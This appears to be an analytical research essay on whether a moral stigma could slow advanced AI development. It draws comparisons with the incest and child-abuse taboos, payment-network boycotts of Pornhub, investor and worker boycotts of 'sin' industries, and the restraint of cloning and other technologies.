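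The five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at that time, however, so there was plenty left for others. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use. This concentration could be one of Miller's chokepoints, depending on whether the suppliers can replace one another. If a developer needed all five, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of refusing on moral grounds, the chance of at least one refusal would be 67 percent. If any one of them would do, all five would have to refuse, and the chance of that is 0.03 percent. In practice one supplier might be too small to replace the others, so a developer that lost several might shrink without having to close.

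Other developers are not far behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap between open and closed models may be larger, since *How far behind are open models?* presents evidence that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two.

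If the leaders stopped, the delay would probably be longer than these gaps suggest, because the followers would have to make more of the discoveries themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

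Developers who are not deterred might still build the technology. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In his view, restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admits she has little evidence. Both expect a delay, but Grace values it more because even a year gives safety researchers time to work and the public time to change its mind.

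The longer a stigma must delay a technology, the more developers it must deter, because any given ability keeps getting cheaper. The price of running a model at a given level of performance on standard tests falls five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), though the cost of creating one may fall more slowly. Suppose the cost of creating a system of fixed ability fell threefold a year. A system that cost $10 billion today would cost $1.1 billion in two years and about $40 million in five. If the number of capable developers grew from five to 100 as a result, and a stigma deterred each of them with 99 percent probability, the chance that it would stop the system would fall from 95 to 37 percent. A partial stigma can thus delay the most advanced systems while they are expensive, but it is unlikely to prevent a particular system permanently.

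### Who is left in the lead

A delay could still do more harm than good if the most scrupulous developers leave first, as Scott Alexander feared. The unilateralist's curse supports this concern, since a developer who goes ahead after the others have held back is likely to be the one who rates the danger lowest. Suppose that the most careful developers have 30 percent of the field's resources and leave. Less careful developers then lead the field, which loses 4.6 months if nobody takes over the computers left behind, but hardly any time if rivals rent them.

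Grace doubts that the leader's character matters much. She argues that if developers cannot control a superhuman system, the good intentions of whoever switches it on will not help. She also describes a model in which a careful developer competes with a reckless one that puts no effort into safety. If the careful developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero, but half of the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. With the numbers Grace chose, that benefit is worth more than the chance of winning.

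Her result depends on the careful developer staying in the field and the rival using what the careful developer learns. A stigma on building advanced AI could have that effect if it spared safety research and made such research the respectable alternative. But Miller imagines researchers leaving for cybersecurity or games, where they would do nothing to make the remaining developers safer.

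## What do the taboos on incest and child abuse achieve?

Zoltu's two examples of a sufficient stigma, incest and child molestation, are poor guides to how strong a new stigma must be. Most people never want to commit incest, so it might be almost as rare if nobody punished or shunned those who did. Child abuse remains common even though the law punishes it severely.

### The incest taboo

*Incest Taboos and Kinship* (Read, 2014), a review of three books on the subject, reports that most societies, and perhaps all, forbid marriage between parents and children and between brothers and sisters. The rules for other relatives vary widely. More than 10 percent of the world's marriages are between first or second cousins. Some communities regard a cousin as the ideal spouse, while others treat such a marriage as incest. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, who trace descent through mothers,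 forbid a man to have sex with his mother's sister but encourage a match with his father's sister, who is just as close to him by blood.

Even the core of the incest taboo has had exceptions. Tongan custom required a wife to outrank her husband, so the only suitable wife for the highest-ranking men was a sister. Siblings also married in Roman Egypt, though scholars disagree about how common this was outside the elite.

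Legal enforcement varies too. Sex between consenting adult relatives is legal in ten countries, including France, Spain, India and China, according to a list Read took from Wikipedia in 2013. Some of these laws may have changed since. Comparing these countries with ones that prosecute could show how much legal punishment adds to the taboo, but nobody knows how often such relationships occur.

DNA evidence shows that births from incest are rare in Britain. Children of close relatives inherit many identical stretches of DNA from both parents. In *Extreme inbreeding in a European ancestry sample from the contemporary UK population*, Yengo, Wray and Visscher (2019) looked for people in whom such stretches made up more than a tenth of the genome, a larger share than the children of first cousins usually have. Among about 450,000 volunteers, they found some 120, or roughly one in 3,652. The method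 misses every relationship that produced no child.

One explanation is that people are born with a tendency to avoid incest. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that those who live closely together in early childhood develop a sexual aversion to one another. Much of the evidence comes from unrelated children who grew up together. Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a baby girl as a future wife for their son, and these marriages had more divorces and fewer births than ordinary ones. On Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in communal peer groups, few people married within their own group. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (2011) discusses 14 such marriages. In 12 of them, the couple had shared a group only after the age of three, and in eight of those, only after six.

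Read doubts that this evidence shows an inborn aversion. The Taiwanese couples grew up as brother and sister, so the taboo itself may have spoiled their marriages. He reanalysed the divorce rates of girls adopted before their first birthday. The rate was flat where the boy was three or younger when the girl arrived, then fell steadily with the boy's age. Older boys were more likely to remember that she was not a sister. If time spent together were the cause, he argues, the rate should fall among the younger boys too. But the flat part of his graph has only four data points. He also cites interviews in which many adults from kibbutzim recalled a strong attraction to their peers.

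Other evidence favours some kind of aversion to incest, whatever its origin. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* (2018) cites literature reporting that close relatives rarely mate even where custom doesn't discourage it. In that study, people chose which of two hypothetical cases of inbreeding to avoid, and their choices were similar whether the case involved them or someone else. This could be how private distaste turns into condemnation of others. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults online and found that those who felt less disgust at the idea were more likely to report past sexual contact with a sibling. Closeness in childhood had only a small, indirect effect. The participants had volunteered, so the survey is a poor guide to how common such contact is.

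Social explanations of the incest taboo start from what people gain by marrying outside the family. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that families acquire allies when they marry their daughters to outsiders. He cited Arapesh villagers in New Guinea, who had told Margaret Mead that a man who married his sister would have no brothers-in-law to hunt and garden with. In one of the books Read reviews, William Durham suggests that people banned inbreeding because they noticed its ill effects on children. He also points out that many aversions never became taboos.

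Read even questions whether the taboo has done much to prevent inbreeding. Many harmful genes cause illness only in a child who inherits two copies, so a population that inbreeds for many generations tends to lose them. In 12 species of captive primates, mating between parents and offspring or between siblings raised deaths among the young by about 40 percent on average. The equivalent estimate for humans is about 17 percent, and Read infers from the difference that human ancestors were fairly inbred. But people in a small, isolated band would become inbred even if they all avoided their siblings, because everyone available to marry would be a cousin of some kind. The genetic evidence therefore can't show how well people obeyed the core prohibition.

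Whichever explanation is right, most people give up little by obeying the incest taboo. Someone with an aversion has no temptation to resist, and someone who marries outside the family gains in-laws. In the tipping formula from the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, a person who gains more from a norm than others could take away in penalties will follow it even if nobody else does. The incest taboo may come close to this case. A stigma on AI, however, would have to persuade people to leave well-paid work that many of them are proud of. We can't infer from the rarity of incest how much punishment that would take.

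### How the norm against child abuse developed

The norm against child abuse is a closer comparison, because people had to build much of it and did so fairly recently. English law set the age of consent at 12 in 1275, and Parliament didn't raise it to 13 until 1875. A bill to raise it to 16 had stalled until July 1885, when the journalist W. T. Stead published an exposé of child prostitution in London. Parliament passed the bill the following month. In the United States, most states had an age of consent of 10 or 12 in 1880, and by 1920 almost all had raised it to 16 or 18.

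Doctors took longer to recognise violence in the home. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey described infants who had both broken limbs and bleeding around the brain, with no accident to explain the injuries. In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues described what they called the battered-child syndrome, and urged doctors to consider that parents might be responsible. Between 1963 and 1967, every American state passed a law requiring doctors to report suspected abuse. Sexual abuse received less medical attention at first, and Kempe was still calling it a hidden problem in a 1977 lecture.

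Britain was slower to require reporting. Parliament included a duty to report child sexual abuse in the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent in April 2026 (Dave, 2026, *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*), 59 years after the last American state passed its first reporting law. The government will bring the Act's measures into effect in stages.

Few adults in 1950 would have defended beating a baby. But doctors were reluctant to suspect parents, and no law required them to act on any suspicions they had. The norm against battering infants was therefore widely shared well before it was strongly enforced. Attitudes to sexual abuse were less settled. A British group, the Paedophile Information Exchange, campaigned openly against age-of-consent laws from 1974 to 1984, which would be hard to imagine now.

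This history partly supports Zoltu's suspicion that a cultural stigma takes a very long time to become strong. A century and a half passed between the first of these changes in English law and the reporting duty. But some of the steps were fast. The age of consent rose within about a month of Stead's exposé, and the American reporting laws took five years from Kempe's article. Both followed evidence of harm that the public or the medical profession found hard to ignore.

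### How much abuse continues

Strong condemnation has not ended child sexual abuse. *Prevalence of sexual violence against children and age at first exposure* (Cagney, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) combined 460 sources and estimates that, worldwide in 2023, 18.9 percent of women and 14.8 percent of men had experienced unwanted sexual contact before the age of 18. A related analysis, *Disease burden attributable to intimate partner violence against females and sexual violence*, puts the total at about 1.01 billion people aged 15 and over.

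The estimates are rough because Cagney and colleagues had no usable data on women in 63 of 204 countries and territories, or on men in 127, and filled the gaps with a statistical model. Their definition covers contact by anyone, including other children, so it is broader than the child molestation that Zoltu mentions. They think the true figures are probably higher, because many survivors do not tell interviewers what happened.

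Among women aged 20 to 24, the estimated share who had been abused as children barely changed between 1990 and 2023, from 18.2 to 18.6 percent. Among men of the same age it fell from 15.7 to 13.1 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. We can't conclude from this that stigma has no effect, because nobody knows how much abuse there would be without it, and a real decline could be hidden if survivors have become more willing to speak. Researchers also know very little about how many people commit abuse. One offender can harm many children, so the share of adults whom the stigma fails to deter could be far smaller than the share of people who have been victims.

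Secrecy is one reason the norm fails so often. Other people can punish only what they find out about, and a child may be too frightened or too young to tell them. In the survey by Babchishin and colleagues, only 14 of 114 incidents of coercive contact between siblings led to an arrest. According to the factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the British authorities estimate that up to 840,000 people in the country have a sexual interest in children, and they have identified only a minority of these people. Universal condemnation may encourage secrecy, because a family that discovers abuse by one of its members has a lot to lose if others find out.

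The stigma and the law are far more effective against open organisation. No lawful company sells child abuse, no investment fund holds shares in it, and nobody presents new methods at a conference. A criminal trade persists, and the UK government reports that offenders increasingly run websites for profit. But they cannot borrow from a bank, enforce a contract in court or advertise openly for skilled staff.

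### AI-generated abuse material

Offenders now use generative AI to make abuse imagery, so this stigma also applies to a new technology. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14 percent more than in 2024. *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 in 2024, which implies that still images fell by about a third. In the first half of 2026 the charity assessed 6,310 still images, about 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These figures count what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked, but nothing in them suggests that the stigma is halting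 the material's spread.

British law already banned the images, including computer-generated ones, but not the tools for making them, which offenders create by adapting ordinary image models and sometimes sell to one another. The 2026 Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years. The published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the offence as prospective, so ministers still have to bring it into force. The charity had found evidence of offenders misusing a mainstream image model by March 2023, so Parliament took about three years to pass a ban even though almost no one defended the practice. In March 2026 the charity was still urging the European Union to ban the tools.

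The UK government states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who adapt models specifically for abuse. Offenders therefore benefit from research that lawful companies paid for and carried out for other customers, and do not need investors or laboratories of their own. The stigma on what offenders do has not stopped companies from building better image models.

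Lawful companies do respond when they risk being stigmatised themselves. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image editing by its chatbot, Grok, after an outcry over users making it sexualise pictures of women and children. X promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of people in revealing clothes, and to block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where that is illegal (The Independent, *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*, 2026). Because the second measure depended on national law, it did not cover users elsewhere. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the limits but continued its investigation.

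The public may want rules for the general technology as well as for its worst use. In a British poll reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82 percent of adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. But people can want safer products without thinking that anyone should be ashamed to build AI.

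### Differences from AI development

Incest and child abuse are both extreme cases of stigma. No lawful firms sell child abuse, but a milder stigma might also have harmed such firms, so Zoltu's examples cannot show the least stigma needed to restrain an activity. Developing advanced AI also differs from both in ways that affect what any stigma could do.

| | Incest between adults | Child abuse | Development of advanced AI |
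|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see it? | Rarely | Rarely | Largely, through companies and data centres |
| Does it need institutions? | No | No | Yes, while it remains expensive |
| Who is harmed? | Disputed if both consent | An identifiable child | Mostly people in a disputed future |
| Does it have large lawful benefits? | No | No | Yes |

The first two differences make AI easier to restrain. Abuse remains common even without lawful companies engaged in it, because an abuser can act alone in a private home. A leading AI developer needs investors, chips and skilled staff, so a stigma that cut developers off from lawful finance and open recruitment could slow AI much more than the same exclusion reduces abuse, even if fewer people shared the stigma and enforced it less harshly. This advantage disappears once anyone can download and adapt a model, as the spread of AI-generated abuse material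 illustrates.

The other two differences make it harder to create a stigma that strong. Stead and Kempe could point to children who had already suffered, while people who fear superintelligence are warning of a catastrophe that has not happened and that many informed people do not expect. Developers can also defend their work in public and sincerely believe that it will cure diseases or make people richer, and their customers and shareholders have reasons to agree. Almost no one will publicly defend child abuse, yet British legislators wrote their ban on abuse tools narrowly enough to spare the companies whose models offenders adapt.

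## What does weak stigma do to a profitable industry?

Zoltu supported the profit claim with the example of pornography, which is booming even though many people look down on it. Miller, who had taught courses on human sexuality for 20 years, replied that a pornographic film needs only a couple of performers, a crew of two or three and a few thousand dollars of equipment, far less than AI needs.

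Zoltu answered with the example of Pornhub, a free video site. He put its staff at about 150 and, if an AI search tool was right, its revenue at $100 billion a year. He concluded that companies of that size could build AGI even if society stigmatised the work. The revenue figure is more than 200 times too high. *Inside Pornhub's finances* (Saacks, 2023) reports that MindGeek, which owned Pornhub and many other adult sites, told potential investors it had taken in $460 million in 2018. That total is plausible, since The Irish Times found in filed accounts that the subsidiary that collects MindGeek's subscriptions took in $220.9 million that year.

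OnlyFans, a subscription site with mostly adult content, is larger. Its users paid $7.2 billion in 2024, and the company kept $1.4 billion of that, according to Outlook Business' *OnlyFans Owner Received $701Mn in Dividends as Platform Eyes Multibillion-Dollar Sale*. Even the $7.2 billion is only 7 percent of what Zoltu attributed to Pornhub.

MindGeek's 2018 revenue would have covered about four days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company like Pornhub therefore could not pay for frontier AI, regardless of public opinion. Pornography still supports Zoltu's narrower point that a business can do very well under mild stigma. OnlyFans made a pre-tax profit of $715 million in the year to November 2025, 5 percent more than the year before, according to Benzinga's *OnlyFans Owner Took More Than $700 Million in Dividends Before His Death* (2026).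 But nobody knows how much bigger the industry would be without the stigma.

### The card networks and Pornhub

Pornhub also provides the best evidence against Zoltu. On December 4, 2020, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof published an investigation into videos of rape and child abuse on the site. Six days later, Visa and Mastercard stopped customers from using their cards there (Associated Press, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020). On December 14, Pornhub announced that it had removed everything uploaded by unverified users (Reuters, *Pornhub pulls videos from unverified users after allegations of illegal content*, 2020).

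*Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, by the economists Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), examines what happened next. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Madio and colleagues reported counting 13.8 million videos on an archived copy of the site from December 9 and 2.9 million on one from a week later, a fall of 79 percent. Visits to MindGeek's sites fell by 41 percent within a month.

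Much of the audience moved to other sites. Over six months, visits rose by 10 percent at the large rival sites and by 55 percent at small fringe ones, which had looser rules and often carried pirated or malicious material. According to the slides, MindGeek lost 25 to 28 million visits a day, while the large rivals gained 27 to 43 million and the fringe sites 6 to 7 million. The cut-off changed what one company was willing to host, but these figures show no sign that people watched less pornography.

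MindGeek also survived. Its managers estimated that the card ban would cut its 2022 earnings by as much as 40 percent but still expected an operating margin of almost 30 percent, according to Saacks. They were presenting these figures to potential buyers, so they had a motive to be optimistic. Performers lost money too. One told Fortune (2023) that she hoped the payment companies would come back and restore the income she and others had earned from selling videos on Pornhub.

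The card networks were reacting to rape and child abuse, which almost everyone condemns. Mastercard's stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *Mastercard and Visa cut off payments to Pornhub* (2020), was that it had found violations of its rules against unlawful content. The stigma on pornography can't explain all this, because the networks had processed Pornhub's payments for years despite that stigma, and they banned only some of MindGeek's sites. The breadth of the condemnation fits Zoltu's view that a norm must be nearly universal, but only two companies had to enforce this one.

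Press exposure determined when Pornhub acted. Exodus Cry, a Christian anti-trafficking group, had campaigned against the site long before Kristof's article. Christianity Today's *Pornhub Removes Majority of Videos in a Victory for Exodus Cry* (2020) calls the article a major boost to that campaign. Neither the law nor public morality changed that week. Even before the card ban, the article led Pornhub to promise to verify everyone who uploaded a video. Performers had been asking for that for years, and MindGeek's executives had ignored them. The company deleted the existing videos only after the card ban.

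Fear of the courts probably mattered too. Once a national newspaper has reported on illegal videos, a payment company will struggle to claim later that it didn't know about them. Serena Fleites is suing both MindGeek and Visa. According to The Logic, she claims that MindGeek knowingly distributed explicit material of her at age 13, and that Visa profited from it. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must face new allegations of this kind (McGrady, 2026, *Court: Visa Must Face Claims of Monetizing CSAM*). Nobody has proved the claims against Visa, but years of litigation are a good reason to drop a customer. Stigma, legal danger and publicity all pushed the networks in the same direction, so we can't tell from this case what disapproval would have done by itself.

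### Payment refusals over lawful material

Some later cases involve less legal danger. In 2025 Steam, a large online shop for computer games, removed a number of sexually explicit titles. Its owner, Valve, blamed pressure from Mastercard. Mastercard denied judging any game and said it allows all lawful purchases. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?*, the demand came from the payment processors that connect shops to the card networks, which cited a Mastercard rule against "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". Because the rule also covers brand damage, a processor can refuse a legal sale that might hurt Mastercard's reputation.

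Publishers of adult manga, or Japanese comics, have had similar trouble. Manga Planet announced in January 2025 that the payment company Stripe had stopped serving it because of its adult content. It closed its digital platform in March 2026 and named payment restrictions as one of the causes. FAKKU, a larger specialist in the genre, lost a long-standing processor without warning shortly before Christmas 2025 but stayed open and looked for other ways to take payment. *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options* (Tai, 2026) also lists several Japanese shops and video sites that had to stop accepting Visa or Mastercard.

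These are the clearest examples of a weak stigma restraining a profitable trade. Few people feel strongly about explicit comics, and many adults buy them. FAKKU's managers blamed automated compliance checks and a misunderstanding of the genre, so the supplier may have closed the account without anyone there disapproving of the comics. A cautious supplier can enforce a norm it doesn't hold if a customer is too small to justify a closer look.

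Payment companies can also face pressure not to refuse customers. In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning the refusal of financial services for political or similar reasons. On March 26, 2026, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sent letters warning four payment companies against refusing customers over their political or religious views, according to Holland & Knight's *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters To Payment Industry* (2026). The letters were written with conservatives in mind, and it is unclear whether they protect sellers of explicit games. But an American banking regulator had also listed adult entertainment among nine industries whose access to financial services the largest banks had restricted. If enough powerful people reject a stigma, they can make it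 risky for a supplier to act on it.

### When investors refuse

A company can raise money to expand by selling shares in its future profits. If some investors shun it, the others must buy more, and they will do so only at a lower price. The company then gives up more of its future profits for each dollar it raises, so the buyers get a higher return. Economists call the return that investors demand the cost of capital.

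Suppose a project would cost $110 million to build and earn $10 million a year indefinitely. If investors demand an 8 percent return, the project is worth 10/0.08, or $125 million. If they demand 10 percent, it is worth only $100 million, so the company will abandon it. A much more lucrative project would go ahead either way.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, looked for this effect in American companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Between 1980 and 2006, institutions held about 23 percent of the shares in these companies, compared with 28 percent in comparable ones. Pension funds, universities and other institutions that must answer to the public held less of these stocks, but mutual funds and independent advisers, including hedge funds, did not. On average, 1.3 analysts followed each "sin stock", compared with 1.7 for its peers.

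The shares were also priced 15 to 20 percent lower than those of similar firms, relative to measures such as book value. From 1965 to 2006 they returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, even with tobacco left out. That is a substantial penalty for the companies, close to the one in the example above. The companies also borrowed more, which Hong and Kacperczyk attribute partly to the greater privacy of debt markets.

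But stigma may not be the only cause. *The price of sin* also points to the risk of lawsuits, which tobacco companies faced on a large scale until their 1997 settlement with state governments. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* describes earlier research suggesting that weak competition in these industries is another explanation. A company with few competitors can earn high profits regardless of who owns its shares.

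Theoretical models predict a much smaller penalty from a boycott. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a market in which some investors refuse to hold polluting companies, and a company cleans up once its higher cost of capital outweighs the expense of reform. In the model, with realistic numbers, green investors must hold more than 20 percent of all funds before even one polluter reforms. At the time they held at most 10 percent. An AI developer would tolerate a much higher cost of capital before it gave up building advanced systems, because it might have little business left afterward, whereas a polluter can reform and stay in business.

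Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reduce the effect to a short formula. The extra return that the shunned companies must offer is roughly

m × V × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²).

Here m is the return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, about 6 percentage points a year. V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market, s is the share of wealth whose owners shun them, and ρ is the correlation between the returns on shunned and other shares. If investors with a fifth of the wealth leave, s/(1 − s) is a quarter, which is how much more of the shunned shares each remaining investor must hold. This matters little to them if those shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, because they can then offset most of the added risk elsewhere.

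In their 2023 slides, Berk and van Binsbergen set V at 27 percent, s at 2 percent and ρ at 0.93. With these values, the boycott adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the cost of capital. If s is 33 percent, the highest estimate they found, it adds about 0.1 percentage points. The same formula gives the other figures here.

| Share of wealth that shuns the companies | Added cost of capital, percentage points a year |
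|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0.05 |
| 33% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 2.0 |

The formula is an approximation, so the last rows are rough. But the penalty stays tiny until most investors join the boycott and then climbs quickly, which is very close to what Zoltu claimed about stigma in general. The result isn't very sensitive to the other numbers. If the shunned companies made up 40 percent of the market and the correlation were only 0.8, a boycott by a fifth of investors would still add just 0.2 points.

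Evidence from share prices is consistent with the model but imprecise. When a company joined an index of socially responsible American firms, its share price rose by about a quarter of one percent, which Berk and van Binsbergen could not distinguish from zero. They advise investors who want change to keep their shares and vote.

By this formula, about 90 percent of investors would have to join a boycott to produce even 2 of the 2.5 percentage points that Hong and Kacperczyk found. Either lawsuits and weak competition explain most of their result, or other buyers replace the boycotters less readily than Berk and van Binsbergen assume. Hong and Kacperczyk favour the second explanation and report that their results match an adapted version of the Heinkel model. Their estimate is the one most favourable to Miller, but even an extra 2.5 points a year would not deter a developer that expects AI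 to multiply its investors' money.

Miller's spiral of falling share prices also looks unlikely, because a lower price attracts buyers who don't mind the stigma. MindGeek found such a buyer in 2023. Ethical Capital Partners, a firm formed to buy it, promised $400 million, according to The Logic. Another bidder had offered $525 million in 2021, though the lawsuits may explain much of the difference.

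Some companies don't need new investors. OnlyFans paid its owner $701 million in dividends in 2024, more than its pre-tax profit for the year. A boycott of its shares would have lowered the price the owner could sell them for, but would not have stopped the company from growing. Frontier AI developers are more exposed to such a boycott because they raise so much money from outsiders.

### When workers refuse

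In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums partly because the public thought their work discreditable. He predicted that if opinion changed, more people would apply for the work and the pay would fall. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested this idea on the Swiss labour market and in two laboratory experiments.

The researchers asked people how immoral they found various industries, then compared the ratings with the wages of more than 30,000 workers, controlling for age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics. In the first set of industries, those rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15 percent more an hour. In a second set, which research assistants had chosen without knowing the study's purpose, the difference was 7 percent with ratings from students and 9 percent with ratings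 from a broadly representative sample. Some of the wage difference may come from job features that the data don't capture.

The experiments avoid that problem because the jobs differed only in their morality. In the first experiment, 240 people competed in groups of six to work as advisers, who would recommend one of ten options to a stranger. In some groups, the adviser had to recommend a good option. In the others, the adviser had to recommend the only bad option and write that it would save the most children. That option earned the stranger nothing and removed a child's malaria treatment from a donation to UNICEF.

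The dishonest job paid on average 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the honest one, for which the predicted wage was at most 2.90. The gap did not shrink over 15 rounds, even though workers who refused the dishonest job could see others earning more. Employers also filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round. Some workers' reluctance therefore reduced the amount of harmful work but did not end it.

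Before the market opened, everyone played a game in which they could lie for money, and about a quarter lied. These people applied for the dishonest job 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the rest. The two groups showed no such difference in applying for the honest job.

A person might refuse harmful work to reduce the harm, or only to avoid taking part in it. The second experiment separated these motives. The job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most of the Swiss participants disliked. Computer players took any jobs that people turned down, so refusing prevented no harm. Anyone who accepted could give up 0.2 francs to make the transfer smaller, so someone who cared only about results had good reason to take the job. The more honest participants still applied less often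 and asked for more money, and the wage was about half a franc higher than for a comparable job that did good.

Zoltu feared that stigma would leave AI to people who don't mind it, and this result partly supports him. Scrupulous people left even though their places were certain to be filled and they could have done some good by staying. Those who had lied in the game chose the smaller transfer, or its equivalent in the benevolent job, 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. But the people in the harmful job were not indifferent to the harm. They gave up money to improve the outcome more often than people in the benevolent job did, perhaps because they earned more or felt guilty.

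The jobs in the laboratory were plainly dishonest, but many AI engineers think their work is good for the world, so public disapproval might not make them demand higher pay. The Swiss wage data are a better guide here because outsiders rated the industries, but the data include industries such as tobacco and weapons, whose workers presumably know what their products do.

The size of a wage premium also depends on how many people an industry needs. Suppose that 10,000 people can do a job and 9,000 would refuse it at the usual wage. An industry that needs 800 can hire them from the remaining 1,000 and pay little extra. If it needs 3,000, it must pay enough to attract 2,000 of those who would refuse, and may have to pay the other 1,000 the same higher wage. Even then, total costs may not rise much. If wages are 30 percent of a company's costs, a 15 percent premium raises total costs by 4.5 percent.

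### Solidarity among those who stay

Stigma can also bind the remaining workers to one another. The organisational researchers Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner asked in a 1999 article how people in "dirty work", from refuse collectors to exotic dancers, manage to think well of themselves. They argued that the threat to these workers' self-respect helps create strong occupational cultures. Workers redefine the job by its purpose, as when undertakers say they help the bereaved, and pay more attention to its skilled or useful parts. They also discount outsiders' opinions as ignorant or hypocritical, and give more weight to people who support them.

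Ashforth and Kreiner relied mainly on earlier descriptions of particular occupations, so their article does not measure how much solidarity reduces quitting. But it casts doubt on Miller's expectation that AI researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to admiration. An engineer who faces criticism alone might well leave, but one whose whole team faces it has colleagues who can describe the job more favorably, and probably spends more time with them as outside friendships weaken. Mild hostility could be enough to make the team more loyal without giving anyone a strong reason to resign.

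### Small taxes and closed chokepoints

Investors and workers are numerous and their scruples vary, so a company that loses some of them can turn to others who mind less. A weak stigma therefore raises the company's capital and labour costs only slightly. The increase may rule out projects that were barely worth doing, but it won't stop a very profitable one. The profit claim is roughly right for capital and labour.

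Card payments are different because a few networks handle so many of them. The same article also frightened the networks at the same time. If only one had refused to process Pornhub's payments and the other had taken the extra business, Pornhub would have lost far less. Campaigners who cannot persuade the public may therefore do better to target a company's suppliers, as animal-rights activists did with the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. A refusal also hurts less when the customer has other income. Pornhub's free site could still show advertisements, while Manga Planet's digital platform depended on subscriptions.

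How much a supplier would lose by dropping a customer matters just as much. Mastercard and Visa earn fees on a vast range of purchases, so they gave up very little when they dropped one website, and even a slight risk to their reputation could outweigh that loss. There are also few makers of advanced chips and few big cloud companies, as Miller's argument about chokepoints requires. But AI developers spend billions of dollars with them, and some of the cloud companies build AI themselves. A stigma strong enough to make a card network drop a pornography site would probably not persuade these suppliers to give up one of their largest sources of growth.

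## Which technologies have been restrained by norms that many people rejected?

Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and landmines all met moral opposition from people who could not persuade everyone else. Human cloning and the editing of human embryos, which met much broader opposition, offer a comparison. These cases resemble AI more closely than incest or pornography does, because the technologies depended on governments, large companies or trained scientists. They are also harder to interpret, because each technology was expensive, unreliable or easy to replace, and might have struggled even without opposition.

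| Technology | Who held the norm | Main enforcement | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning for birth | Nearly all governments and scientists | National laws, professional disgrace | No confirmed births | High failure rate, little demand |
| Heritable gene editing | Most scientists, with laws in 70 countries | Prison, limits on trials | One known breach, now startups | Safety |
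| Nuclear power | Large parts of the public in many countries | Protests, lawsuits, phase-out laws | Stopped in some countries, slowed in others | Cost, weaker demand |
| GM crops | Much of the European public | Supermarkets, import rules | Planting grew elsewhere | Food scares, few benefits for shoppers |
| Landmines | More than 160 states, without the largest armies | Treaty, publicity | Trade collapsed, use continued | Limited military value |

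### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning humans, and many countries later made it a crime to clone a baby. Governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, with 84 countries voting for it, 34 voting against and 37 abstaining. Many of the opponents wanted to protect research and did not object to a ban on cloning babies.

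No one has produced a confirmed human clone, but stigma is only part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists did not report cloning monkeys by the same method until 2018. A similar failure rate in humans would mean many miscarriages and probably some very sick children. Few people want a clone anyway, since infertile couples have other ways to have a baby. Companies do clone pets and horses for paying customers, so the norm has only confined the technology to animals.

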